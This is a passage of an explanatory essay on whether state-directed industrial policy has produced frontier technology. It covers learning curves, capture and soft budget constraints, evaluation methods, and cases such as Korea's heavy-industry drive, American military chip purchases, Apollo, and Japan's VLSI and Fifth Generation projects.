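# The track record of state-directed industrial policy at producing frontier technology

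## What industrial policy is and how to judge its results

Industrial policy is government action that favours some industries, firms or technologies to change what an economy produces. Governments have long used it to build steelworks and shipyards. Since the Second World War they have also tried to create firms in semiconductors, aircraft, cars and telecom equipment that could match the best in the world, with widely varying results. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, and the European aircraft maker Airbus both started with state money. Governments also funded Concorde, the supersonic airliner that only the British and French national airlines bought, and Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which tried to develop a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence but found almost no market for it.

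Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, treat choice as central to industrial policy. A government chooses to promote one activity and, usually without saying so, not to promote another. The boundary can be unclear because a road, a research tax credit or a course for engineers is formally open to everybody, yet a government may choose it because one industry needs it. A tariff meant only to raise revenue is not industrial policy, even if a domestic industry grows behind it. Fernandes and Reed (2026), in the World Bank study *Industrial Policy for Development*, count policies by their expected effect, regardless of motive. This makes measurement easier but includes many policies that ministers did not think of as industrial policy.

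The instruments differ mainly in who pays and when. Grants and tax relief cost the taxpayer at once. Loans cost little if the firm repays, guarantees cost nothing unless it defaults, and a shareholding may earn a profit, so all three look cheap when the government announces them. In public purchasing, the government supports a firm by buying its products. A tariff makes buyers pay more for the imported good and usually for the domestic one too. Governments also fund research in universities and in their own laboratories. Some with large home markets admit foreign manufacturers only if they form joint ventures with local ones, as a way to demand technology transfer, the movement of know-how between firms. Much of this support comes with conditionality, meaning terms that a recipient must meet to obtain or keep it.

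A single programme usually combines several instruments and changes them over time. China's five-year plan for 2006–2010 named shipbuilding a strategic industry, and the government subsidised production, investment and the entry of new yards. In 2009 it began consolidating existing yards, and from 2013 it periodically decided which of them qualified for priority support. Such changing mixes of instruments make total spending hard to estimate. Juhász and colleagues cite estimates for China and seven other economies that put government spending on industrial policy at between 0.3 and 1.5 percent of GDP. In their own worldwide count for 2010 to 2022, subsidies and export measures make up almost 90 percent of interventions and import tariffs under 1.2 percent, though the count gives a subsidy to one firm the same weight as a plan for a whole sector. A government's ideology does not reliably predict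 whether it will use industrial policy. Ronald Reagan protected American steel, cars and motorcycles, and Margaret Thatcher offered Japanese carmakers incentives to invest in Britain.

### The economic case

Juhász and colleagues group the arguments for intervention under three headings, and each calls for a different remedy.

Spillovers are benefits, such as knowledge, that reach people or firms who did not pay for them. A firm that works out how to make a new product bears the whole cost of the experiment, but rivals can hire away its engineers, and later entrants can learn from its results whether the product is profitable. Because the firm collects only part of the benefit, it will experiment less than would be worthwhile for the country. The textbook remedy is a subsidy equal to the benefit that goes to others. The same reasoning applies to national security, because a manufacturer that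 buys cheaper chips abroad does not weigh the harm that dependence on foreign suppliers might do to everyone else.

Some investments are profitable only if other firms invest too. Suppose a chip factory is profitable only with specialist chemical suppliers nearby, and the suppliers are profitable only with a chip factory to sell to. Neither has a reason to invest unless the other does, even though both would profit if they both invested. In principle, a government can solve this at no cost by helping the firms coordinate their plans or by guaranteeing each of them against loss. It pays nothing on the guarantee if it is right that the investments will succeed together, but if it is wrong, the guarantee becomes a subsidy.

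The last argument concerns inputs that only the state will supply. Roads, schools and ports favor some industries over others, though economists tend to treat them as neutral. A port has to be built near the copper mine or near the steelworks, and a technical college has to teach particular subjects. The Costa Rican Institute of Technology, for example, designed a degree in semiconductor manufacturing with Intel, the American chipmaker. Governments are "doomed to choose", in a phrase that Juhász and colleagues take from earlier work by Ricardo Hausmann and Dani Rodrik, so they may as well choose deliberately.

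The gains from industrial policy may still be small. Fernandes and Reed report one estimate that correcting spillovers across industries would add between 0.59 and 2.06 percent to GDP. The fastest-growing trading economies of East Asia and Eastern Europe grew by more than 7 percent every year for long stretches, so most of that growth must have come from other sources.

### Learning and the cost of arriving late

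Firms in frontier industries most often ask for help on the ground that they are behind and the leader's experience keeps them there. Unit costs tend to fall as a producer accumulates experience, an effect that economists call learning by doing. The usual formula is

c(Q) = c(1) · Q^(−b)

where Q is the number of units made so far, c(1) is the cost of the first one, and b measures how steeply cost falls. The engineer Theodore Wright noticed the pattern in aircraft production in 1936. Each doubling of Q cuts cost by the same proportion, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives as 1 − 2^(−b) and calls the learning rate. For a learning rate of 20 percent, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

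Suppose an entrant has made 1,000 units and now has a unit cost of $100. A leader that has made 8,000 units is three doublings ahead. If each doubling cuts unit cost by 20 percent, the leader's cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 of the entrant's, or about $51. If the leader sells at cost and the entrant matches that price, the entrant loses $49 on its next unit. If the leader stops improving, the entrant has to make another 7,000 units to match the leader's cost, losing about $98,000 in total on sales of $358,000. If the leader also makes another 7,000 units, its cost falls to $42, and the entrant's cost of $51 is still 22 percent higher.

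The formula fits some products better than others. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, the price of solar panels fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of installed capacity for more than four decades, from $106 to $0.38 per watt. Bicycles, fridges and coal power plants show no such steady decline. Economists have also measured a rate for chips. Causation is harder to establish, because cheaper goods sell more, so falling costs may drive output rather than the reverse. It is also hard to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Where production grows at a fairly constant rate, the two rise together, and forecasts based on either are much the same, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). The best evidence that experience itself matters comes from the Second World War, when military need, not price, determined how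 many weapons governments ordered. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer found that weapons prices fell faster while wartime production surged and more slowly once demand shrank.

A steep learning curve alone does not justify public money, because a firm that could keep what it learned would treat the $98,000 as an investment and seek a bank loan. The classic defence of an infant industry, one that cannot yet compete but might if the state protected or subsidised it while it learns, also relies on spillovers. *When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz, 2005) models an industry of many small firms in which everything one firm learns passes at once to its domestic rivals and nothing passes abroad. Each firm therefore ignores the future savings that its own output makes possible and produces too little. The best remedy in the model is a subsidy on output, because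 a tariff also distorts what consumers buy. If the learning period is short enough to ignore interest, the subsidy on each unit should equal the gap between today's cost and the cost at which learning will stop. In the example, where learning stops at $51, the subsidy starts at $49 and falls to zero.

The government has to keep cutting the subsidy as costs fall, which takes both information and resolve. Melitz finds that import quotas can work better than tariffs, and sometimes better than subsidies, because the protection a quota gives shrinks automatically as the domestic industry improves. Also, an entrant that only matches the leader's costs and makes the same product saves its customers nothing. The country must then recover its $98,000 through costs that later fall below the leader's, a product that differs usefully from the foreign one, or the safety of a second supplier.

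### Information, capture and the soft budget constraint

Critics mostly grant that markets fail in these ways. They doubt that governments can do better, and they give two reasons.

One difficulty is a lack of information. Nobody can observe a spillover directly, so a ministry has to guess which industries produce them and how large they are, and every applicant has a reason to claim large ones. Fernandes and Reed quote the trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati, who called such external benefits "the first refuge of the scoundrels".

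The other is capture, the diversion of public support from its stated purpose to influential firms or officials. Argentina set up a special incentive regime for Tierra del Fuego in 1972 and has repeatedly extended it since. In 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published a version of this objection in answer to Rodrik, who favours close collaboration between officials and firms. It argued that politicians and bureaucrats will end up deciding whose private interest counts as the public one.

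Juhász and colleagues answer that poor information and strong lobbies also affect schools, hospitals and pensions, and that economists who study those fields ask how the state should act but seldom whether it should. That is fair, but the objections are stronger in some industries than in others. In an advanced industry with two or three domestic firms, each firm knows far more about the technology than the ministry does and is large enough to get the government's attention.

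A related problem begins after the government has chosen. The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that socialist states never shut down loss-making enterprises. In Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), his colleague Gérard Roland explains that, as a result, firms that could not fail barely responded to prices and demanded ever more inputs, and shortages spread through the economy. Kornai called the cause the soft budget constraint, a firm's expectation that the state will rescue it if it loses money.

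*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) applies the concept to market economies as well as socialist ones, and compares it with other commitment problems, in which someone makes a sensible promise and later has reason to break it. Suppose a government puts $100 million into a plant, the plant runs over budget, and it now needs another $50 million, after which it will earn $60 million. Nobody would have agreed at the start to spend $150 million to earn $60 million. But the first $100 million is gone, and a minister who compares the further $50 million with the $60 million it will bring in will pay. Managers who can foresee this have little reason to control costs or to admit early that the project is a bad one. Maskin thought capitalist economies were less prone to the problem than planned ones but "hardly immune", and pointed to the Asian financial crisis.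 The temptation to keep paying is presumably greatest with a national champion, a firm the government selects and supports to compete with foreign leaders, because there is no second firm to fall back on.

Any sensible set of bets made under uncertainty will include failures, and Juhász and colleagues conclude that governments should be judged on whether they can let losers go, not on whether they can pick winners. Suppose a government makes ten bets of $100 million each, and one returns $1.5 billion while the other nine return nothing. It makes a profit of $500 million. If it then puts another $100 million into each of the nine losers and they still return nothing, it loses $400 million overall. The US Department of Energy guaranteed a loan to Solyndra, a solar-cell maker that failed, and made a similar arrangement with Tesla, which survived. Solyndra's failure alone doesn't show that the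 policy was bad, but the government kept backing the company long after its poor prospects had become clear. In Chile, four successes, most notably salmon farming, reportedly covered the cost of every other venture supported by the semi-public Fundación Chile.

Withdrawing support from failing industries is easier than predicting which will succeed, but it is still hard, because an industry that is improving slowly can look the same for years as one that will never succeed. Fernandes and Reed suggest setting a fixed end date of about ten years, with an extension only if productivity in the supported industry is rising faster than in industries without support. They concede that most developing countries lack the data to apply this rule. Governments once used export sales as the test, since foreign customers have no obligation to buy from a national champion, but World Trade Organization rules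 now prohibit all but the poorest members from tying subsidies to exports.

### Four yardsticks

A programme can do well by one measure and badly by another, so it pays to keep four questions apart:

1. Did the programme build an industry?
2. Did a firm reach the technology frontier, the best performance that any firm in the world can deliver commercially at that date?
3. Did the firm or industry survive without aid?
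4. Were the gains worth the cost?

John Stuart Mill held that protection for an industry must be temporary and that the industry must become viable without it. Charles Francis Bastable added that the cumulative benefits must exceed the cumulative costs. Melitz calls the combined test clear and intuitive but hard to apply, because benefits and costs both change as learning proceeds.

American tinplate shows how the answers can differ. In 1890 the United States put a heavy tariff on imported tinplate, and within ten years domestic production had largely replaced imports. American prices took about twenty years to fall to those of Britain, the industry leader. But the World Bank's *Industrial Policy for Development* (2026), a conference briefing on Fernandes and Reed's study, reports that the oil, canning and roofing businesses that bought tinplate lost more than its makers gained. Even without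 the tariff, the industry would have appeared later, because American iron was getting cheaper.

Fernandes and Reed find that, with few exceptions, recent studies measure only the effectiveness of industrial policy (whether the favoured activity grew) and not its efficiency (whether the benefits exceeded the costs). The difference matters because a subsidised firm may grow at its competitors' expense. When researchers varied the share of businesses that received cheap credit across 78 retail markets in China, the recipients did better and their direct competitors did worse.

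The question about the frontier needs the most care because it covers two achievements, catching up with the frontier and moving it. In catch-up, others have already shown that the product can be made and sold. Officials know what to ask for and can measure progress against the leader's price, while firms can license the technology or hire people who understand it. A government trying to move the frontier has none of these aids. Several designs may be possible and all may fail, and without a foreign leader for comparison, it is much harder to distinguish a failing project from a pioneering one. Success at catch-up is therefore weak evidence of an ability to invent. Finep, Brazil's innovation agency, gave grants for promising research proposals, and the firms that received them grew, but their patents relied heavily on foreign patents and the work coincided with imports of machinery. The World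 Bank briefing classes the result as adaptation of foreign technology more than invention.

Catching up is hard partly because producers at the frontier keep improving. Fernandes and Reed describe a projection for the ten-year subsidies that the United States introduced in 2022 for making solar-panel components. In the projection, the subsidies raise the American share of the world market from 2 percent to a peak of 32 percent, but foreign producers keep improving, and the share falls to about 10 percent by 2050, long after the subsidies expire. Holding the peak would require subsidies that last much longer than a decade.

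## How to tell whether state support caused success

When a subsidised industry does well, the subsidy may be the reason, or the industry might have done well without it. Economists first tried to tell which by checking whether industries that got more state help improved faster than others in the same country. They found little sign of this in Turkey and Japan.

### Early studies of Turkey and Japan

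In Turkey, any firm that began to make a previously imported product could ask the government to ban the import, and the government usually agreed. Krueger and Tuncer (1980), in *Microeconomic Aspects of Productivity Growth Under Import Substitution*, argued that such protection can be worthwhile only if the protected industries cut their costs faster than others do. They measured total factor productivity, which grows when output rises faster than the combined use of labour, capital and materials. It grew by 1.84 percent a year in Turkish private manufacturing between 1963 and 1976, but none of the industries that the government had pushed hardest reached that average. Productivity grew by 0.46 percent a year in chemicals and fell by 0.93 percent a year in basic metals. Krueger and Tuncer suspected that protection itself was to blame, since a firm with a secure share of the home market gained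 more by raising output than by cutting costs.

Their evidence was weaker than it looked. In 1994 the economist Ann Harrison ran statistical tests on data the pair had published in 1982 and found that productivity had grown faster in the more protected Turkish industries.

The Japanese results have held up better. *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (Beason and Weinstein, 1993) measured how favourably the government treated each industry relative to the average. Labour and capital moved towards the favoured industries, but a disproportionate share of the help went to slow-growing industries and to those with decreasing returns to scale, where adding labour and capital raises output less than proportionately. The paper found no evidence that the help raised productivity. *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade* (Pinkovskiy, 2008), a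 student replication for the 1990s, found no robust link either. It also showed that such comparisons are fragile when a country has only about twenty industries. Mining received by far the largest tax breaks while its productivity fell, and leaving it out made tax relief look effective.

### Why a good and a bad government can look the same

All these comparisons ignore the reason why a government helped one industry more than another. Juhász and colleagues put that choice into a small model. An industry would grow at rate A if its market worked perfectly. A market failure of size θ, between 0 and 1, cuts this to (1 − θ)A. A subsidy s, also between 0 and 1, closes that share of the gap, at a cost φα(s) that climbs more and more steeply as s rises. Growth is then

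g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

where φ is low for a capable administration and high for a clumsy one. The government chooses the subsidy that maximises

λg + π(s)

where π(s) is the political benefit of paying it, such as the gratitude of a well-connected firm, and λ is the weight that the government gives to growth. An outside economist can observe s and g, but not θ, φ or λ.

In an invented country, Northland, the government cares only about growth, A is 10 percent, and a subsidy of s takes 5s² percentage points off growth. Growth is highest where a slightly larger subsidy would add as much growth as it takes away, which is where 10θ = 10s, so the government sets s equal to θ. One of its industries has a small market failure (θ = 0.2) and another has a large one (θ = 0.6). In a second invented country, Southland, markets work perfectly, every industry would grow by 8.5 percent without help,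 and a subsidy takes 7.5s² points off growth. The government there subsidizes industries only to please its friends, and one industry has more of those friends than the other.

| Industry | Subsidy (s) | Growth without subsidy | Effect of subsidy | Growth observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland, small market failure | 0.2 | 8.0% | +0.2 | 8.2% |
| Northland, large market failure | 0.6 | 4.0% | +1.8 | 5.8% |
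| Southland, few friends | 0.2 | 8.5% | −0.3 | 8.2% |
| Southland, many friends | 0.6 | 8.5% | −2.7 | 5.8% |

An economist who sees only the subsidies and the observed growth will find the same negative correlation in both countries. Yet ending the larger subsidy would cut the recipient industry's growth to 4 percent in Northland and raise it to 8.5 percent in Southland. Northland's weaker industry stays behind despite the help because closing the gap completely would cost 5 points and leave growth at 5 percent, which would not be worth it. Noahpinion's *A few economists are starting to think seriously about industrial policy*, a 2023 blog post, compares blaming subsidies for slow growth to blaming hospitals for fatal heart attacks because many victims had been to one.

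A positive correlation between subsidies and growth would be just as hard to interpret. In the model, the two would rise together if industries differed only in how capably the state could help them. But a researcher could attribute the correlation to those differences only by assuming that politics and market failures were the same everywhere.

The model undermines the early studies' unfavourable verdict but does not support a favourable one. It is also a better defence of some policies than of others. An infant industry is supposed to outgrow its market failure, so critics can fairly expect the correlation to turn positive after a decade or two. Beason and Weinstein's study covered 35 years, long enough for that change to appear. Their finding that the government favoured industries with decreasing returns is also harder to explain away than the correlation with productivity, because a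 government trying to promote learning would have had little reason to favour those industries.

### What natural experiments can settle

Because governments choose whom to help, one way to isolate the effect of support is to study cases where some producers were protected by accident. Between 1806 and 1813, Napoleon's blockade against Britain kept British cotton yarn out of some parts of France more effectively than others. Réka Juhász found that the better protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity and kept their lead after the blockade ended. Temporary protection can therefore have lasting effects, as the infant-industry argument requires. France as a whole also went from a net importer of cotton textiles to a net exporter, although the evidence that the blockade caused this is weaker.

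Shipbuilding in North America gave a more mixed result. In the late nineteenth century, British competitors had difficulty reaching the Great Lakes, and tariffs sheltered yards on the Atlantic coast of the United States but not those on Canada's Atlantic coast. W. Walker Hanlon found that shelter from British competition made yards more likely to switch from wooden ships to metal ones. There is little sign that the sheltered yards ever became competitive on the world market.

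Such studies can show that a market failure exists and that protection or money can overcome it. They are much weaker evidence on whether a government would find the right industry and stop paying in time. Juhász and colleagues describe the problem as one of accidental policy. A researcher who isolates the random part of a subsidy learns what would happen if the state distributed money at random. Critics can object to good results because real ministers hand out money under pressure from lobbyists, and supporters can object to bad results because nobody ever proposed choosing industries by lottery. Both objections apply to one British study because European Union rules decided which regions could receive aid.

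The cotton mills also show why it is hard to judge support firm by firm. Many of the early mills laid out their factory floors badly, and later entrants copied the layouts that worked. Anyone who evaluated only the pioneers would have found public money going to inefficient firms, even though the whole industry had learned from their mistakes.

### South Korea's heavy industry drive

*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) studies a policy that South Korea adopted for reasons that had little to do with how its industries were performing. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would no longer give its Asian allies direct military support. South Korea had no arms industry, while North Korea had spent the 1960s building one. In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee launched a drive to develop six sectors: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals.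 Firms in these sectors received tax breaks, exemptions from import duties on their supplies, and a large share of the state's "policy loans", which made up half of all domestic credit and had interest rates averaging 5 percentage points below the benchmark. The drive ended after Park was assassinated in 1979.

Lane compared the targeted industries with the rest of manufacturing, before and after 1973. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the change in the untargeted industries to estimate how the targeted ones would have changed without the drive. The two groups had grown at similar rates from 1967 to 1972. Afterwards, relative to the others, the targeted industries more than doubled their output and raised their labour productivity by over 15 percent. The gap remained after the support ended.

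Exports took longer to respond. After 1973 the targeted products became 10 percentage points more likely to make up a larger share of the country's exports than of world exports, which economists call a revealed comparative advantage. Most of this change came late in the drive or after it, so someone evaluating the policy in 1976 might have called it a failure. Industries that bought steel, chemicals and other targeted goods also grew, but suppliers to the targeted industries gained little.

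The design assumes that the two groups would have kept growing in parallel without the programme. Lane's best evidence for this is that foreign lenders expected no takeoff. In 1969 the World Bank helped to block an early steel mill because, it said, Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". But the planners borrowed parts of the programme from a Japanese plan for 1958 to 1968, and used Japan's experience to judge where Korea had potential. Since these industries had already taken off in Japan, a neighbour with a similar history, some of them might have taken off later in Korea without help. The most detailed data also start only in 1970, which leaves three years before the programme to check whether the groups were growing in parallel.

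The study also cannot separate the effects of cheap loans from those of tax relief or duty exemptions, because the same industries received all of them. Targeted industries cut their costs more than other industries did as they gained experience, but this evidence of learning by doing is only correlational, because many other things changed in the same years. Much of the extra output came from more workers, machines and materials. In factory-level data, which exist only for the years after the drive, total factor productivity was 0 to 6 percent higher in targeted plants than in other plants in the early and middle 1980s. The results are therefore much more informative about building an industry than about reaching the technology frontier, since a country can acquire a comparative advantage in steel by making ordinary steel cheaply.

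Other governments probably could not expect the same results, also because Korea's circumstances were unusual. Lane argues that the threat of invasion kept lobbying out of the choice of industries. That makes it easier to isolate the policy's effect, but it also means the estimate comes from a policy with unusually little capture by industry. Juhász and colleagues, who include Lane, call Korea's industrial drive "almost certainly exceptionally effective". They compare it with Bruce Blonigen's study of steel policies in many countries, which found that support for steel in developing countries worsened the export performance of industries that bought steel, the opposite of what happened in Korea.

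### What the gains cost

Comparing targeted and untargeted industries cannot show whether the country as a whole benefited. Lane finds that investment in the untargeted industries did not fall, so the drive did not simply move investment from one group to the other. But investment in the untargeted industries might have grown faster if half of the country's credit had not been reserved for official purposes.

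Telling whether state support caused a country's success requires a model of its whole economy. Choi and Levchenko, in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, built one for Korea from records of subsidies to individual firms. For 30 years after the subsidies stopped, the firms that had received them grew faster than firms that never had. In the model, this happened because firms learned by doing, but a shortage of credit had kept them from investing in learning on their own. The model's estimates show that the benefits of the industrial drive exceeded its costs and that Korean welfare would have been 3 to 4 percent lower without it. That would be a good return on a public programme, but something else would have to explain most of Korea's rise from poverty. Unlike the firms' growth rates, the welfare estimate depends on the model, because nobody can observe a Korea without the drive.

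The costs of protecting an industry have sometimes exceeded the gains, even when the industry made rapid progress. In the 1980s, Brazil reserved its microcomputer market for domestic producers. Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein found that these producers improved quickly but never caught up, because the world's leading producers were improving quickly too. They estimated the country's loss at about 20 percent of what Brazilians spent on microcomputers. The government abandoned the policy in the early 1990s.

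The American steel rail industry could not compete in the 1860s. The government put a tariff on imported rails, and a few decades later the industry led the world. Congress then removed the tariff. Keith Head estimated that the country gained overall, although railway builders lost more from expensive rails in the early years than they saved from cheap ones later. Denmark's subsidies for wind power also brought a net gain, in a calculation that counted the environmental benefits as well as the industry's sales.

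As the Danish case suggests, the result can depend on what the economist counts. Juhász and colleagues ask how to value the security benefits of a shipbuilding industry. American yards built ships very quickly during the Second World War, and they might not have done so if the country had never learned to build metal ships. A calculation made in 1910 would have left out that benefit. A narrow estimate of costs and benefits can therefore be wrong in either direction, though this does not justify adding any figure a ministry likes.

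### Famous winners and notorious failures

Most arguments about industrial policy rely on well-known cases. Juhász and colleagues describe the usual debate, in which supporters point to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China, and opponents answer with Concorde or Proton, the Malaysian national carmaker. Supporters blame such failures on poor execution, and opponents reply that East Asia might have grown even faster without the policies.

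Advocates and critics of industrial policy both choose their cases by the outcome, which makes the cases almost useless as evidence of cause. Suppose governments support 50 firms and 5 become world leaders, while 5 of 50 similar firms without support also become leaders. The support has made no difference. But a historian who begins with the ten leaders will find that five received state money, and can write a persuasive account of how a far-sighted ministry created each of those five. Such an account suffers from survivorship bias, because few people will write the histories of the other 45 supported firms, which have closed or been absorbed by competitors. In an industry where every government pays subsidies, all the leaders and all the failures will have received state help.

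The bias can also work against the state. People are more likely to remember a supersonic airliner that lost money than a modest grant that helped a parts supplier stay in business, so someone who starts from the best-known failures will conclude that governments only waste money.

Statistical studies avoid some of this but have their own selection problem. Researchers tend to look for natural experiments where history already suggests that support might have worked. Economists have written about Korea because it grew so fast, and the recent literature on American wartime and Apollo research spending also began with well-known successes. Noahpinion adds that the run of favourable findings may partly reflect publication bias, journals' tendency to prefer studies that find an effect.

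Lane classed a Korean industry as targeted if it appeared in the laws that launched the drive, regardless of how it fared later. The average therefore includes the disappointments as well as the successes, which makes the sample fair within Korea. But the study covers only one of the governments that have tried such a drive, so it can't show how these drives usually turn out.

A fair study across countries would select programmes from budgets, laws and development plans as they stood when each programme began. It would follow every programme to a date fixed in advance, including those that a later government cancelled or merged into something else. It would compare them with firms that applied for support and did not get it, or with the same industry in countries that did not support it. Costs would include the higher prices that buyers paid and any rescues after the original budget ran out.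 The unit of analysis would be the programme rather than the firm, as the case of the French cotton mills suggests.

It is hard to tell whether state support caused success in frontier industries, because the world has only a few makers of large airliners or advanced chips and governments have helped nearly all of them. These are too few cases for any statistical method to show much. The next best evidence comes from comparing programmes that had similar aims but used different instruments, or from following one firm through a change in the terms of its support. With either approach, researchers need to ask what the firm could have done without the state, given the technology, customers and finance already available to it.

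## Public purchasing and joint research at the technology frontier

A government that wants a new technology can promise to buy it if someone develops it, and can pay for research that firms would not fund themselves. The United States did both on a huge scale between 1940 and 1970. Later, Japan and then the United States paid competing firms to do research together, which worked much better for chips than for artificial intelligence.

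### How the American military bought chips

In the 1950s, engineers built circuits by soldering transistors together. Every extra transistor added joints that could fail, a serious problem in missiles. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Army, Navy and Air Force each funded a different solution. The industry instead settled on the silicon integrated circuit, a single chip containing many transistors and their connections. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor had invented it in 1958 and 1959, largely with their companies' own money.

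The armed forces did more for the chip as customers. Early chips cost much more than the separate parts they replaced, so few civilian firms wanted them. The designers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft bought them anyway, because they needed light, reliable computers. According to figures the economist John Tilton published in 1971, the average chip cost $50 in 1962, when the military was practically the only buyer. In 1965 the military still bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits, according to Goldberg and colleagues. By 1968, in Tilton's figures, the average price had fallen to $2.33 and the military's share of the market to 37 percent.

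Orders on that scale let firms learn to mass-produce chips before they had many civilian customers. Taxpayers in effect paid for the early chips, which cost the most to make. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that in modern chip factories, unit cost falls by around 22 percent each time cumulative output doubles. At that rate, unit cost falls by 92 percent over the ten doublings from 1,000 chips to about a million.

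The government also made firms share what they learned. The military required its contractors to pass technology to one another, and antitrust policy spread it further. AT&T, whose laboratory had invented the transistor in 1947, settled an antitrust case in 1956 by agreeing to license its existing patents to nearly all American firms free of charge and to stay out of most markets beyond telecom. Forced sharing can discourage investment, but it probably did little damage here because the government was paying for much of the work.

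Nobody can say how much later the chip industry would have developed without the military. Computer makers would surely have wanted chips once they were cheap, so military purchases probably sped up a development that would have happened anyway. But someone had to buy chips while they were still expensive, and both firms that invented them were already selling transistors to the military. The episode is better evidence about how to buy new technology. The services backed the wrong research, but this did little harm because, as buyers, they specified what a circuit had to do and bought whichever design did it.

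### The tanker and the Boeing 707

A military order also helped American jet airliners develop. In the early 1950s Boeing spent about $16 million of its own money on a prototype that could become either an airliner or a tanker for refuelling bombers in flight. It first flew in July 1954, a few months after two crashes had grounded the British Comet, the first jet airliner. Airlines were slow to order another jet, but the Air Force urgently needed new tankers because its propeller-driven ones were too slow for its jet bombers. It ordered Boeing's tanker within months and eventually bought more than 700. It also let Boeing build airliners in a government-owned plant, so the company could spread the cost of engineers, tools and factory space over both aircraft. The airliner, the 707, entered service in 1958.

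Boeing's main competitor, Douglas, had no tanker order, yet its DC-8 entered service only a year after Boeing's 707. The tanker order therefore can't explain why the United States had jet airliners, but it helps explain why Boeing, until then a minor maker of airliners, overtook Douglas, the market leader. Military support for the engines is harder to discount, because the first versions of both aircraft used civilian models of engines that Pratt & Whitney had developed for the military. European governments later cited this kind of help to defend their launch money for Airbus.

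### What wartime research and Apollo left behind

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat 2023) tries to measure how the Office of Scientific Research and Development affected the places that received its money. The agency spent more than $500 million during the Second World War on radar, penicillin and other military needs. Gross and Sampat compared counties and fields of technology that produced many inventions with this money against those that produced few, before and after the war. Those with more funding later had more patents, more new high-tech firms and more employment in those firms, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat think the effects lasted because inventors and firms do better near others in their field, so a place that gets ahead attracts more of them. However, the agency gave its contracts to the strongest laboratories it could find, and the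 comparison is valid only if those places would not have pulled ahead anyway.

The same problem arises with the Apollo programme. NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4 percent of all federal spending, and its contractors' workforce grew from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. NASA was in a race, so it hired firms that already looked promising. To get round this, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies a country needed in space, then searched for them in American patents from before 1958. They could then identify which industries in which counties had the right skills before NASA existed, regardless of whom NASA later chose. They followed these industries from 1947 to 1992 and compared them with others.

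Employment, output and capital in the industries with the right skills grew by 35 to 50 percent relative to the rest. There were no measurable gains for other industries in the same counties or for neighbouring counties. The favoured firms became bigger but hardly more productive. Kantor and Whalley calculate that each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to local output. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for ordinary government spending.

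That number is imprecise, because it is four-fifths lower than the gain of $1.60 per dollar that Kantor and Whalley reported in their 2023 working paper. But even the earlier figure was no higher than the usual estimates for other government spending at the time, so neither version supports the popular belief that Apollo paid for itself through new technology.

In *Technological spillovers*, a 2025 podcast interview with the American Economic Association, Kantor suggests that Apollo had few side benefits because it "cobbled together ideas that were already existing", and that basic science would have done more. This may be right, but the wartime agency also paid mainly for applied work, and its effects lasted for decades. The two studies' findings may conflict less than they seem to. Gross and Sampat's results concern patents, new firms and jobs, and Kantor and Whalley also found that jobs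 grew, but they found almost no effect on productivity.

Both studies, like Lane's of South Korea, make comparisons within one country, so neither establishes how much the country as a whole gained. If Apollo's chip orders raised output by 3 percent in counties with space industries and by 2 percent in all others, comparing the two groups would show only the 1-percentage-point difference. Kantor and Whalley used a model of trade and migration to estimate the national effect and found it close to the local one. They add that they probably underestimated the spread of technology because they left out universities, NASA's own research centres, foreign countries and every sector except manufacturing. For the wartime agency, the local comparison could instead overstate the national gain. If its research centres grew by attracting inventors from elsewhere, the rest of the country lost some of what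 they gained.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, avoid this problem by using data for the whole country. They report a strong link between federal spending on non-defence research and later productivity growth in private firms. They estimate that the increases in research spending that Congress authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 would, if fully funded, raise American productivity by 0.2 to 0.4 percent after seven years or more. That is a high return on the money, but it is an average over many kinds of research and can't be used to judge whether the Pentagon's chip orders were worth their cost.

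### Joint research on chips

In the American cases, the government mostly dealt with firms one at a time. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which also controlled which firms could license foreign technology, brought competitors together for joint research on chips in 1976 and on artificial intelligence in 1982. American chipmakers copied the idea in 1987 with a consortium called SEMATECH.

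| | VLSI project | Fifth Generation project | SEMATECH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and period of public funding | Japan, 1976–80 | Japan, 1982–92 | United States, 1987–96 |
| Goal | Denser memory chips, to match IBM | A new kind of computer that reasons | Chip manufacturing as good as Japan's |
| Budget | About ¥74 billion, 40 percent of it public | ¥54 billion, nearly all public | $200 million a year, half of it public |
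| Organisation | Five firms, with a joint laboratory and their own | One institute, with engineers on loan from firms | Up to 14 firms in one consortium |
| Result | Members took the lead in memory chips | Working machines with almost no users | Members kept paying after public funding ended |

In the mid-1970s Japanese computer makers believed that IBM was about to use memory chips far denser than any they could make. MITI got Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba to set up a joint laboratory for very large-scale integration (VLSI), which means putting more than 100,000 components on one chip. Its staff of about 100 researchers worked on problems all five firms shared, such as how to print finer lines on silicon. The firms designed their own products and spent most of the project's money in their own laboratories. The project also ordered prototypes of chip-printing machines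 from Nikon and Canon, which later became two of the world's main suppliers.

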